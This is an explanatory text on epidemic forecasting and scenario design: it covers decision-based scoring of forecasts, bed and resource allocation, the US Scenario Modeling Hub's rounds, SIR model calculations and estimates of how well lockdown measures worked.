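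Turning points were still difficult to forecast in 2025. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluated 20 weekly rounds of forecasts from that year's winter season, each reaching 28 days ahead. The COVID-19 forecasts were slow to reflect the rise at the start of the season. Near the peaks in hospital admissions, the real-time estimates suggested that activity was still increasing.

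Even if AI or better data eventually lets forecasters predict every turn, their forecasts still won't tell a government what its options would achieve. Poland's third wave, which peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021, shows why. Most models, and the ensemble, predicted that cases would keep rising, but two Polish models predicted the turn well. Their teams later said they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, as it did on 27 March, and had also allowed for possible seasonal effects.

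If a minister had seen those two forecasts on 22 March and decided that daycare centres and hair salons could stay open because cases were about to fall, the minister would have made the same mistake as the official who saw only the forecast of 12,000 deaths. The inaccurate forecasts, in which cases kept rising, were probably a better guide to what would happen if the government did nothing.

The weighted interval score only compares forecasts with what happened under the policy the government chose, so a good score doesn't show that a model can compare policies. The two Polish models simulated individual people and included restrictions, so their teams could have made the missing comparison by rerunning the models without the closures.

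### From a forecast to a number of beds

Accuracy matters to a manager who is only trying to cope with the epidemic, but the most accurate forecast isn't always the most useful one, because usefulness also depends on what the manager does with the forecast.

Take a manager who is deciding how many beds to open in one hospital. Each extra staffed bed costs $C$, whether or not anyone uses it, and each patient who needs a bed and doesn't get one counts as a loss of $L$. Another bed is worth opening as long as the chance that a patient will need it, multiplied by $L$, is more than $C$. The manager should therefore stop at the forecast's quantile of

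$$1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If a bed costs £1,000 and the manager values an unmet need at £10,000, the best number of beds to open is the 90% quantile of the forecast number of patients. With a median forecast of 100 patients and a 90% quantile of 140, the manager should open 140 beds. A forecast with an excellent median but a poor upper tail would lead to a bad decision here. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that the weighted interval score in effect averages over many decisions of this type, with different ratios of cost to loss.

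The manager also needs a forecast of occupied beds, which depends on length of stay as well as admissions. Fifty admissions a day with an average stay of eight days will eventually fill 400 beds, and if stays lengthen to ten days the same admissions will fill 500. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* describes how England's modellers produced combined projections of bed occupancy as well as admissions and deaths.

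Dividing a fixed supply between several places is a different problem. Suppose an official has 300 beds to divide between two regions. Forecasters expect 100 patients in the first and 200 in the second, and each forecast is an exponential distribution, which makes low numbers the most likely but allows for very high ones. If a region expects $\mu$ patients and gets $x$ beds, the expected number of patients without a bed is $\mu e^{-x/\mu}$. Giving the regions 100 and 200 beds leaves an expected

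$$100e^{-1} + 200e^{-1} \approx 110$$

patients without one. Giving them 150 each leaves

$$100e^{-1.5} + 200e^{-0.75} \approx 117$$

The equal split is worse because it leaves the first region with a 22% chance of running out of beds and the second with a 47% chance. Moving one bed from the first to the second would add 0.22 to the expected number of patients without a bed in the first region and subtract 0.47 from the number in the second. The official should keep moving beds until both regions have the same chance of a shortage, which is 37% when the first has 100 beds and the second has 200. Gerding and colleagues show that the same rule holds for any number of regions and for other distributions. Each region gets the same quantile of its own forecast, and the quantile is chosen so that the allocations add up to the total supply.

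In this example, the best split depends only on the ratio of expected patients between the two regions. If national restrictions would halve the expected number in both, the best split is still 100 and 200. The official therefore doesn't need to know whether the restrictions will happen, which is useful when nobody can predict the government's decision. But if only one region might impose restrictions, or if they would work much better in one region than in the other, the best split does depend on whether they happen.

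### Scoring forecasts by the shortages they would cause

Gerding and colleagues turn the rule into a score. They divide the supply according to a forecast. Once they know how many patients each region has, they count those who went without but would have been covered under a perfect division. Suppose the two regions end up with 80 and 290 patients. The split of 100 and 200 beds leaves 90 patients in the second region without a bed. With 370 patients and 300 beds, 70 would have gone without under any split, so the score is the remaining 20.

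One study judged forecasts of US hospital admissions by how well they would have guided the division of a limited resource between states. The forecasts looked two weeks ahead during the first Omicron wave, in the winter of 2021–22. The study assumed that the country had 15,000 units of the resource and that each new admission needed one. For 3 January 2022, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best weighted interval score of the ten models, but the third-worst allocation score. It would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The CU-select model gave the best allocation that week, although it had predicted too few admissions almost everywhere. Its errors were mostly in the same direction, so its proportions between states were closer to correct.

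Over 13 weeks, the two scores ranked the models similarly, but the model with the best weighted interval score ranked fourth for allocation. The hub's ensemble ranked first for allocation, with an average of 389 avoidable shortages.

The researchers also tried dividing the supply by population, with no forecast at all, which led to an average of 464 avoidable shortages. No individual model did better. The naive baseline, which in effect divides the supply by the latest admissions, did worse, at 594. With the ensemble, about 75 fewer patients a day went without than under the population rule, which any official could apply using census figures. That is a useful but small gain from 15,000 units. It might be larger or smaller in practice, because the exercise was hypothetical and ignored the cost of moving supplies. The gain also depends on how scarce the resource is, since almost any sensible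 division does about equally well when there is far too little or more than enough.

Other researchers have also studied the gap between accuracy and usefulness. In *From metric to action*, Mills, Irons and colleagues (2025) developed a framework that evaluates forecasts by their value for particular decision-makers and particular events in an epidemic. When they applied it to weekly COVID-19 case forecasts, ensembles were often the most valuable, but not for every decision-maker, place and time. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) also argues that the usual scores can rank models but weren't designed for decision-makers. In the standard cost-loss problem, someone can pay a known cost to avoid a possible larger loss, and should pay if the probability of the loss exceeds the cost divided by the loss. A hospital faces this kind of decision when it considers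 cancelling next week's routine surgery.

None of these scores compares policies. Gerding and colleagues explicitly assume that sending a resource somewhere doesn't change how many people will need it. This assumption is reasonable for beds, oxygen and ventilators but not for vaccines, which they therefore leave out.

### Beds that take months to build

The same rules are much harder to use when the supply takes months to arrive. A health service that starts building and staffing extra wards in September may not have them until December, when the number of patients will depend heavily on what the government did in the autumn.

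Suppose the service would need 500 extra beds in December if the government imposes restrictions and 6,000 if it doesn't. If the loss from an unmet need is five times the cost of a bed, the service should build up to the 80% quantile. That quantile is 6,000 beds if the forecaster puts the probability of restrictions at 75%, but only 500 at 85%. The number of beds the service builds would therefore depend on a small change in the forecaster's guess about government policy.

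A health service with no influence over restrictions still needs a forecast that averages over possible policies, but it may be impossible to make a reliable one. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* argues that changing restrictions and new variants limit meaningful forecasts to short horizons, especially for cases, and contrasts such forecasts with scenarios. Given the two scenarios, the service can at least look for a plan that is tolerable in both, such as preparing the buildings now and hiring most of the staff only if the restrictions don't come.

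A government that controls both the beds and the restrictions, however, can impose restrictions and build 500 beds, or impose none and build 6,000. It should compare the full costs of each combination.

### Where to run a vaccine trial

Choosing where to run a vaccine trial is also an allocation problem, but the sponsor wants places where many people will be infected. Researchers compare infections among volunteers who received the vaccine with those among volunteers who received a placebo, and they can't reach a conclusion until enough people have caught the disease. If 15,000 volunteers receive the placebo and 0.5% of them are infected each month, that group has 75 infections a month. At 0.1%, it has 15, and reaching the same total takes five times as long.

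Lopez and colleagues report that county-level case forecasts helped in choosing vaccine trial sites, and Gerding and colleagues mention a team that recommended sites to a major sponsor. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* also notes a proposal to use short-term forecasts of incidence in vaccine trials. But these forecasts reached only a few weeks ahead, and Lopez and colleagues found that they were generally less reliable for small counties than for large counties or states. A sponsor has to open the site, recruit volunteers and give the vaccine time to work before infections count toward the trial's results. It therefore needs to know incidence several months ahead, and incidence that far ahead depends on local restrictions.

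Ranking sites by their average forecast can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose the sponsor needs 150 infections among those 15,000 volunteers and is choosing between two states. In the first, 0.6% of people will be infected each month if the governor imposes no restrictions and 0.1% if the governor does, and the two are equally likely. In the second, 0.3% will be infected each month either way. The first state has the higher average, at 0.35%. But a trial there would take either less than two months or ten, for an average of nearly six, while a trial in the second state would take a little over three.

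A full probability distribution for each state would reveal this risk. But a sponsor who splits the volunteers between two states also needs to know whether both are likely to impose restrictions at once, which separate forecasts for each state don't show. If both governors follow the same federal advice, splitting the volunteers gives little protection. Projecting infections in every candidate state under the same few scenarios, with and without national restrictions, would let the sponsor choose a mix of sites that produces enough infections in each scenario. The sponsor can't influence the restrictions, so it would also want a rough probability for each scenario before paying for sites that are useful in only one of them.

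## Designing the set of scenarios

The vaccine sponsor needs projections for every candidate state under the same few scenarios. Runge and colleagues treat choosing these scenarios as a problem of experimental design. Each scenario is like a treatment in an experiment, and a difference between two results is informative only if the designer knows exactly how the scenarios differed.

### Starting from the decision

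The designer should begin by writing down who is deciding what, and by when. It is much easier to choose scenarios for "Who should be offered a booster this autumn?" than for "What will happen this winter?" Loo (2025) describes a round of projections that began this way. The CDC's vaccine advisers were due to discuss boosters in June 2024, so the US Scenario Modeling Hub compared possible recommendations for the following year: boosters for nobody, for people at high risk, or for everyone eligible.

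Each option should be an action the decision-maker can take. A minister can close restaurants but can't order "40% fewer contacts". A scenario that assumes 40% fewer contacts leaves the minister to guess which closures would achieve that.

One option should be to continue the current policy, which isn't always the same as doing nothing. In 2023–24, the American recommendation already covered everyone eligible. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 18* (2024) projects that, if the virus kept evolving quickly, vaccinating people at high risk would prevent 76,000 hospitalisations over the next year compared with vaccinating almost nobody, and recommending boosters for everyone would prevent another 28,000. An official considering limiting the recommendation to people at high risk needs the second figure, because it estimates how many more hospitalisations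 that change would cause. If the scenarios had covered only the two extremes, the official would have seen a single benefit of about 104,000 and wouldn't have known that vaccinating people at high risk achieved nearly three-quarters of it.

A scenario that nobody expects to happen can still be a useful baseline. The hub's first round, in December 2020, included a future without vaccination, although regulators had already approved a vaccine. Subtracting the other scenarios' projections from the projections for that one gave the total benefit of the vaccination programme.

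### Decision axes and uncertainty axes

A scenario axis is a factor that varies across the set of scenarios, and the values it takes are called levels. The levels of a decision axis are policy options, such as offering boosters to everyone over 18 or only to those over 50. The levels of an uncertainty axis are possibilities the decision-maker can't choose between, such as a new variant appearing or not appearing. Combining two axes with two levels each gives four scenarios, which is called a 2 × 2 design.

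Vaccine uptake can be an axis of uncertainty or a policy axis, depending on who uses the scenarios. MADMC's *Comparative Guide to Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026), from the University of Minnesota, gives the example of flu vaccine uptake among older adults falling by 10%, 20% or 30% in a mild or a severe season. Uptake and severity are both uncertainties for a hospital manager, but uptake is partly a decision for a health department that can pay for clinics and reminders.

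A factor can change from a decision to an uncertainty for the same people. Runge and colleagues classed vaccination and restrictions as decisions in the hub's first four rounds, when health agencies were deciding how hard to push for each. By May 2021 the agencies seemed "somewhat resigned" to what people chose to do, so Runge and colleagues classed both factors as uncertainties in the fifth round.

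When uptake depends on both a policy decision and how the public responds, the designer can separate the two. The decision axis becomes whether to run a campaign, and each scenario includes a range for how many people respond. The official can then compare the options without assuming that the campaign will work.

### Six purposes for a set of scenarios

Runge and colleagues describe six purposes. Four of them involve only uncertainties and differ in how people will use the results.

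| Purpose | What the scenarios vary | Epidemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Options | More or less vaccination, with stronger or weaker restrictions (US, March 2021) |
| Sensitivity analysis | Uncertainties, to find which ones affect the results most | R of 2.2 or 3.0, with 3 or 4.5 days between one case and the next |
| Situational awareness | Uncertainties, to show what may be coming | Omicron's severity and its ability to evade immunity (US, January 2022) |
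| Horizon scanning | Uncertainties at extreme levels, to prompt preparation | Bird flu adapting to spread between people |
| Forecasting | Uncertainties, with a probability for each scenario | A mild or severe variant, weighted by the evidence for each |
| Value of information | At least one option and one uncertainty | Vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 or not, with or without a new variant (US, September 2021) |

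The value-of-information design is arguably the most important for policy, because it shows whether the best option depends on something nobody knows yet. Suppose a health service can offer the existing booster in September or wait until December for an updated one. Without a new variant, 9,000 people would die with the September booster and 12,000 with the December one. With a new variant, 20,000 would die with the September booster and 15,000 with the December one.

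If the scenarios had varied only the booster date and assumed no new variant, September would have looked like the obvious choice. Varying only the variant would have shown officials how bad the winter might get but not what to do about it. With all four scenarios, they can see that better information about variants might change their decision. If September had been better both with and without a new variant, they could have chosen it without waiting for that information.

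### How the US hub worked

In the first months of 2020, American modelling teams studied different interventions under different assumptions, so their results were hard to compare. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023) recount in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* that officials had to decide on lockdowns without combined evidence from the models. A trial project then used 17 models to compare ways of reopening, and released its results that autumn. The Scenario Modeling Hub started with five teams in December 2020, as the first vaccines arrived and agencies wanted to know how much longer restrictions would be necessary.

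A round usually began with a question from the CDC or another health agency. A coordinating group drafted scenarios and worked through them with the modelling teams and agency staff on weekly calls. Most rounds used a 2 × 2 design. Between 4 and 12 teams ran their own models for each round. They compared their first results on a call and could revise them before the coordinators combined them. The hub typically released its projections about five weeks after design began.

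Runge and colleagues report that designing the scenarios took between 3 and 86 days, with a median of 32.5. Loo and colleagues give only one to three weeks for agreeing on axes and levels, so the two papers probably count different parts of the process. Either is a long time early in an epidemic. Infections that double every 3.4 days, as London's hospital admissions did in March 2020, would double more than nine times in 32.5 days. The hub could move faster in an emergency. It released its first Omicron round on 31 December 2021, using data up to 18 December. Runge and colleagues suggest preparing template designs in advance for the questions that tend to arise at each stage of an epidemic.

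Of the first 17 COVID-19 rounds, 3 were later classed as decision designs, 6 as value-of-information designs and 8 as designs with only uncertainties. Six of the last group were for situational awareness, 1 was for sensitivity analysis and 1 was for horizon scanning. The 3 decision designs all date from December 2020 to March 2021, when agencies were still choosing how to combine vaccines and restrictions. The classification involved some judgement, because the hub hadn't recorded a formal purpose for each round and its projections had several audiences.

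In all 6 of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's value-of-information rounds, the same option was best across the uncertainty axis. For example, *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) reports that a wider booster campaign cut projected hospitalisations by more than 15% with or without a new variant. Runge and colleagues ask whether the hub had picked the uncertainties that mattered most to the decisions.

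The options being compared may be a better explanation. These rounds mostly compared more vaccination with less, or earlier vaccination with later. In a model where vaccines prevent severe illness, more vaccination will nearly always mean fewer deaths, whatever the variant. Ranking the options by deaths alone can't show whether a new variant changes how many deaths a vaccination campaign prevents, and so whether the campaign is worth its cost.

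### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The hub's nineteenth COVID-19 round covered April 2025 to April 2026. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes five scenarios modeled by eight teams. Four combined eligibility (people at high risk, or everyone) with the campaign's start (late June or mid-August), and the fifth had no vaccination. Both eligibility and timing were policy decisions, so the design can't show whether starting in June would still be better if, say, a new variant arrived in midwinter, when protection from a June dose had faded further.

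A 2025–26 round for respiratory syncytial virus, or RSV, did include an uncertainty. RSV is most dangerous to babies and older people. Babies can get protection from an antibody injection or from a vaccine given to their mothers during pregnancy. Older people can have a vaccine too, but the recommendation is for one dose only, so by that winter some were in their third year after vaccination and nobody knew how well protected they still were. The specification from the RSV Scenario Modeling Hub (2025) sets out four main scenarios:

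| | Older people's protection fades slowly | Older people's protection fades quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **High coverage of babies** | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| **Same coverage as in 2024–25** | Scenario C | Scenario D |

In scenarios A and C, the vaccine prevents 75% of older people's RSV hospitalisations in the first year, 68% in the second and 61% in the third. In B and D, the figures are 75%, 38% and 19%. C and D assume that the coverage of babies does not change. A fifth scenario leaves out all the new products, including in the two previous winters.

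Every scenario assumed that the antibody injection prevents 80% of hospitalisations and the maternal vaccine 75%, and that no baby gets both. Every scenario also assumed the same path for vaccine coverage among older people, and that nobody changes their behaviour in response to flu or COVID-19. Teams made their own choices about how many people were already immune, how strongly RSV follows the seasons, and whether vaccination reduces transmission, so the combined projection includes some of the disagreement between experts. If the organisers had fixed everything, the teams' results might have agreed closely without being more likely to be right.

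Each team had to project weekly hospital admissions by age, nationally and for up to 12 states, from 27 July 2025 to 6 June 2026. The hub did not ask for projections of cases or deaths. It planned to finish its report at the end of November, two months after the main campaign to protect babies was due to start. The results would therefore have come too late for the October preparations, but they could have informed a push for higher coverage in midwinter.

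Flu rounds have varied the dominant subtype, existing immunity and vaccine coverage (Lessler 2023, *Scenario Modeling Hub*). The CDC submits its own models to the hub and uses them in its seasonal outlooks (CDC, *Scenario Modeling Methods*). The main uncertainty in the CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* was whether a variant with a moderate ability to evade immunity would take over. ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, runs a similar hub for Europe. Its 2024–25 round estimated how much vaccination campaigns would reduce COVID-19 and flu among people aged 65 and over, and it has since completed an RSV round for 2025–26.

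### Outputs and horizon

Decision-makers need projections of whatever their decision depends on. For school closures, this might include days of lost teaching as well as infections. The projections also have to run long enough to show the options' effects, so the hub projected two years ahead when it compared yearly boosters.

Averaging simulated epidemics week by week can understate the peak demand for hospital beds. Suppose one simulated epidemic needs 1,000 beds at its peak in December and another needs 1,000 at its peak in February. The weekly average never gets much above 500, so a hospital that planned for it would be short of beds in either case. Modellers can avoid this by finding the peak in each simulation before averaging. The RSV hub asked every team for 300 to 600 complete simulated epidemics, which let modellers do this calculation and others that nobody had thought of when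 the round began.

### Setting levels that bracket reality

The levels of an uncertainty axis should usually be set so that the real value falls between them. Runge and colleagues suggest using the ends of an 80% to 95% confidence interval where one exists, and more extreme values for horizon scanning. In the RSV scenarios, the vaccine's effectiveness falls by 10% a year in the optimistic case and by half in the pessimistic one. One observational study had found a fall between these levels, of 30% from the first year to the second.

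Bracketing each factor separately gives less protection than it seems to. If two factors are independent and the true value of each has an 80% chance of falling between its scenario levels, the chance that both do is only 64%.

Levels that are far apart are more likely to have the true value between them, but they make it harder to judge what happens in between. In the made-up region above with 1,000 infections a day, an R of 0.8 leads to about 280 a day after four weeks and an R of 1.2 to about 2,800. An R of 1 would keep infections at 1,000 a day, but an official might assume a number near the midpoint, about 1,550. A middle level is worth adding when the true value is likely to be near the middle.

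A set of scenarios fails worst when it leaves out a factor that turns out to matter. In November 2021, the tenth round of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub varied booster coverage and how fast immunity faded. Omicron then emerged and made the projections obsolete before the hub could release them. For the next round, the hub chose a wide range of severity because so little was known about Omicron. By the time it published the results, it considered two of the four scenarios implausible, but the two low-severity scenarios still seemed plausible.

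### Too many axes and vague conditions

Each factor with two levels doubles the number of scenarios, so five factors produce 32. Few teams could run that many in time, and few officials would read them. Designers therefore have to drop or combine factors.

The hub's second round varied three decisions (social distancing orders, mask rules and vaccine supply) as well as the Alpha variant. Every combination would have made 16 scenarios. The hub cut this to four by putting the most optimistic choices for all three decisions into one package and the most pessimistic into another. These packages show what a strong overall response could achieve. However, the set had no scenario for a governor who was willing to require masks but not close businesses.

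Combining uncertainties can reduce the number of scenarios needed. For its first Omicron round, the hub paired high transmissibility with low escape from immunity, and low transmissibility with high escape. Either pair could explain Omicron's rapid spread, and the other two pairs would have been harder to reconcile with the data.

When several teams model the same scenario, vague conditions can lead them to model different things. If the scenario says "high booster uptake", one team may give boosters to 70% of adults by December and another to 70% of previously vaccinated adults by March. Their results will differ, and an official may mistake this for scientific disagreement about the virus. The hub held weekly calls partly to catch such misreadings, and teams could correct their projections after discussing the first results. The hub also supplied figures where it could. For the nineteenth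 COVID-19 round, it gave every team the same vaccination curves, with a note, *Vaccination Coverage*, specifying that 0.4 in the file means 0.4%, not 40%. Software can catch some other mistakes. Kerr and colleagues describe tools, now used by nearly two dozen hubs, that check each submission against the organisers' list of outputs, horizons and formats.

### Pairing simulation runs

A modeller runs each scenario many times, with different plausible values for whatever is uncertain. Suppose the virus spreads easily in one run and causes 10,000 hospital admissions without boosters and 8,000 with them. In another run it spreads less easily and causes 4,000 without boosters and 3,200 with them. Boosters prevent a fifth of admissions in both runs. But someone who compared the 4,000 admissions without boosters in the second run to the 8,000 with boosters in the first would wrongly conclude that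 boosters had doubled admissions.

Pairing means comparing runs that share the same values for everything except the scenario. If $A$ and $B$ are admissions under two scenarios, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are their standard deviations across runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sigma_{A-B} = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

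Without pairing, $\rho$ is zero, so if both standard deviations are 3,000, the difference has a standard deviation of about 4,240. If pairing raises $\rho$ to 0.95, that falls to about 950. An average benefit of 2,000 fewer admissions would be hard to see without pairing but fairly clear with it. Running many more unpaired simulations would also reveal the average benefit, but only paired runs show how often the boosters help and how much the benefit varies.

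The RSV hub required teams to pair their runs across scenarios, but full pairing isn't always possible. If immunity fades quickly in one scenario, it presumably faded quickly in the past as well, so more people must be susceptible on the first day of the projection, and the paired runs start from different conditions. Chance also makes pairing harder in models that simulate individuals, because one avoided infection can change the rest of the run. And pairing can't correct an error shared by every run, such as an overestimate of how well the booster works.

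### Combining scenarios into a forecast

Modellers can combine a comprehensive set of scenarios into a forecast by weighting each one by its probability. Suppose officials want to know the chance that a new variant will fill the hospitals, and policy is already settled. The four scenarios cross the variant's severity with its ability to evade immunity:

| Scenario | Probability of scenario | Chance that hospitals fill up |
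|---|---|---|
| Mild, low escape | 40% | 5% |
| Mild, high escape | 30% | 20% |
| Severe, low escape | 20% | 60% |
| Severe, high escape | 10% | 90% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 29% chance that hospitals fill up. Forecasters can update the scenarios' probabilities as evidence comes in without rerunning the models. If the next fortnight's data are four times as likely under the mild scenarios as under the severe ones, Bayes' rule raises the total probability of a mild variant from 70% to about 90%, and the chance that hospitals fill up drops to 17%.

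The hub didn't design the scenarios in any of its first 17 rounds to be weighted and combined into a forecast. Many were stress tests, with levels chosen to be far apart or to represent one hypothetical variant out of many. Giving four such scenarios a probability of 25% each would produce something that looks like a forecast but leaves out most of the futures between them.

If one axis is a decision, the official should assign probabilities only to the uncertainties, to avoid the problem with the forecast of 12,000 deaths. In the booster example, if the chance of a new variant is 30%, the expected toll is 12,300 deaths with the September booster and 12,900 with the December one. If the chance is 40%, the tolls are 13,400 and 13,200 respectively, so the December booster becomes slightly better.

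## Projecting the epidemic under each scenario

The booster example used invented death tolls. To project them for a real epidemic, a modeller has to express each policy as a number, usually a percentage cut in transmission, and then run an epidemic model using that number.

There are two main ways to estimate how much closing schools reduces R. One is to count contacts. If a fifth of all contacts happen at school, and people replace a quarter of these with meetings elsewhere when schools close, closing schools cuts contacts by 15%. The other is to look at how R changed in places that closed their schools.

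### The SIR model

The simplest mechanistic model leaves out the exposed group, so each of its $N$ people is susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$), or recovered or dead. Textbooks call the last group $R$, which gives the SIR model its name, but $Z$ avoids confusion with the reproduction number. Three equations describe how people move between the groups:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = \gamma I$$

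An infectious person would infect $\beta$ people a day if everyone were susceptible. Only a share $S/N$ is still susceptible, and as that share shrinks, each infectious person infects fewer people a day. Infectious people recover or die at a rate $\gamma$, so the average infectious period is $1/\gamma$ days. At the start of the epidemic, R is $\beta/\gamma$. If infectious people infect 0.5 people a day for an average of five days, R is 2.5.

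Most restrictions lower $\beta$, the number of contacts a day multiplied by the chance of transmission per contact. Closing workplaces lowers the number of contacts, and masks lower the chance of transmission. If a measure prevents a fraction $e$ of transmission, the modeller replaces $\beta$ with $\beta(1-e)$ from the day the measure starts. Isolating infected people sooner raises $\gamma$, because they stop infecting others earlier. An effective vaccine moves people straight from $S$ to $Z$.

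The same measure can have a different effect in another type of model. Boudreau, Allen and colleagues (2023) model a network in which each person has a fixed set of contacts. If $b$ is the daily rate at which an infectious person infects one particular contact, and $V$ is the share of people who are vaccinated, the chance of ever infecting that contact is

$$T = (1-V)\,\frac{b}{b+\gamma}$$

With no vaccination and $b$ equal to $\gamma$, an infected person has a 50% chance of infecting a given contact before recovering. Masks that halve $b$ reduce this chance to 33% rather than 25%, because people who live or work together have many opportunities to infect each other. In the SIR model, by contrast, halving the transmission rate would halve R.

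### A worked example with one million people

The SIR equations give a simple formula for how many people an epidemic infects before it ends. Dividing the first equation by the third gives $dS/dZ = -RS/N$, and the solution is $S = Ne^{-RZ/N}$ if almost everyone is susceptible at the start. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infectious, so everyone is in either $S$ or $Z$. If $z$ is the share of people who were ever infected, then

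$$1 - z = e^{-Rz}$$

Suppose a disease kills 0.7% of the people it infects and reaches a region of one million people. R is 2.5 without restrictions, 1.5 with moderate restrictions and 1.2 with strict ones. Solving the formula for each gives:

| R | Share infected | Deaths | Infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 89% | 6,250 | 234,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 4,080 | 63,000 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 2,200 | 15,000 |

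The last column shows the largest share of people who are infectious at once, calculated with a related formula, $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$. Moderate restrictions prevent only about a third of the deaths but reduce this peak by almost three-quarters, so they would look much better to an official worried about hospital beds than to one worried about deaths.

The effect of a restriction also depends on which others are already in place. Lowering R by 1.0, from 2.5 to 1.5, prevents about 2,170 deaths, and lowering it by another 0.3, to 1.2, prevents nearly as many again. A small error in the estimated effect of a measure therefore matters most when R is close to 1.

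All these figures assume that the restrictions last until the epidemic ends. Suppose the government then lifts them and people mix as they did before. After strict restrictions, 69% of people are still susceptible, so the next infected visitor infects $2.5 \times 0.69 \approx 1.7$ people and a second wave begins. By the end of that wave, about 79% of people have been infected and 5,550 have died. After moderate restrictions, R is only just above 1 when the government lifts them, so the second wave is small and the total is about 4,300 deaths.

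So the strict restrictions, which looked far better in the table, lead to more deaths if nothing else changes. They are better if a vaccine arrives before they end. How long the restrictions last can therefore reverse the ranking, so a scenario that specifies only what they are is incomplete.

### What the simple model leaves out

The SIR model treats everyone as identical and equally likely to meet anyone else. Applying a 0.7% death rate to every policy makes sense only if the mix of old and young people among the infected stays the same. Closing schools and shielding care homes could cut infections by the same amount but prevent very different numbers of deaths, so modellers usually divide the population by age and estimate how often each age group meets the others.

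People of the same age also differ. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) criticises epidemic models for neglecting most of this individual variability. It can make an epidemic much smaller, because the people who catch a virus most easily tend to catch it first, which leaves a more resistant population behind. If susceptibility in the example followed an exponential distribution, in which a few people are several times more susceptible than average, an epidemic with an R of 2.5 would infect 60% of people instead of 89%. But two models with different amounts of variability can fit the early growth of an epidemic equally well.

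Chance also matters when there are few infections. The equations always produce an epidemic if R is above 1, but a real infected person may infect nobody. In the random version of the SIR model, an outbreak that starts with one case and an R of 2.5 dies out 40% of the time. Boudreau and colleagues argue for comparing interventions by their chances of specific outcomes, such as exceeding a critical number of cases, as well as by the average number of cases. An intervention with a slightly higher average might be less likely to fill the hospitals.

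The basic model also leaves out reinfection, new variants, seasons and travel. Modellers can add any of them, but each addition means more quantities to estimate. The two hardest quantities to estimate are how much each measure reduces transmission and how people behave when there is no measure.

### Estimating the effect of restrictions

The most influential early estimate came from Imperial College London, in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020). They worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 to estimate when people had been infected. They then estimated the changes in R that best explained those infections, allowing R to change only on days when a government introduced a measure. On average, R fell from about 3.8 to 0.66. They attributed an 81% reduction in R to lockdown (interval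 75% to 87%).

The overall fall in R is well supported. Other researchers, using hospital records in France and reported cases in Germany, found similar values of R after the restrictions. The evidence that lockdown caused the fall is much weaker, because most governments introduced all their measures within a few weeks of each other.

Suppose a country closes schools and bans gatherings on the same day, and R falls from 3 to 0.9, or 30% of its earlier level. School closure might have halved transmission and the ban might have cut what remained by 40%, since $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, or the ban might have caused the entire drop. More data from the same country won't separate the two effects. If a second country closes only its schools and R falls by 40%, the modeller can work out that the ban halved transmission in the first country, but only by assuming that closing schools works equally well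 in both.

Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effects of measures other than lockdown, but thought they could identify the effect of lockdown itself. Critics who reran their code disagreed. The model included an extra effect, specific to each country, for the last measure introduced there. In Sweden, which never locked down, the last measure was a ban on public events, and the model estimated that it had cut R by 71%. In the other ten countries, it estimated that the same kind of ban had cut R by less than 2%. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the model attributed most of the reduction in R to that one.

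Flaxman and colleagues had also let the effect of lockdown vary freely between countries and still found large effects everywhere, which addresses the concern that one country's data had driven the result. The critics' objection remains, because lockdown was the last measure in most of the countries, and a model that attributes the largest effect to whichever measure came last would find a large effect in each of them.

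### Separating individual measures

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, tried to solve the problem with more countries. They recorded when 41 governments introduced each of several measures between January and May 2020. For any two measures, their data contained an average of 504 days, added up across countries, on which one was in force without the other. Their model multiplies the effects together:

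$$R_t = R_0\, e^{-(\alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \cdots)}$$

Here $R_0$ is R before any measures, $x_i$ is 1 while measure $i$ is in force and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the measure. These were their main estimates:

| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
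| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | −5% to 31% |

A modeller can use the table to build a scenario. Starting from the average $R_0$ of 3.3, closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people gives

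$$3.3 \times 0.62 \times 0.82 \times 0.58 \approx 0.97$$

which is just enough to make the epidemic shrink. Closing most other businesses as well brings R down to 0.87, and adding a stay-at-home order brings it to 0.75. Brauner and colleagues call the effect of the order small. Even so, with a generation time of five days, 1,000 daily infections would fall to about 450 in four weeks without the order and about 210 with it.

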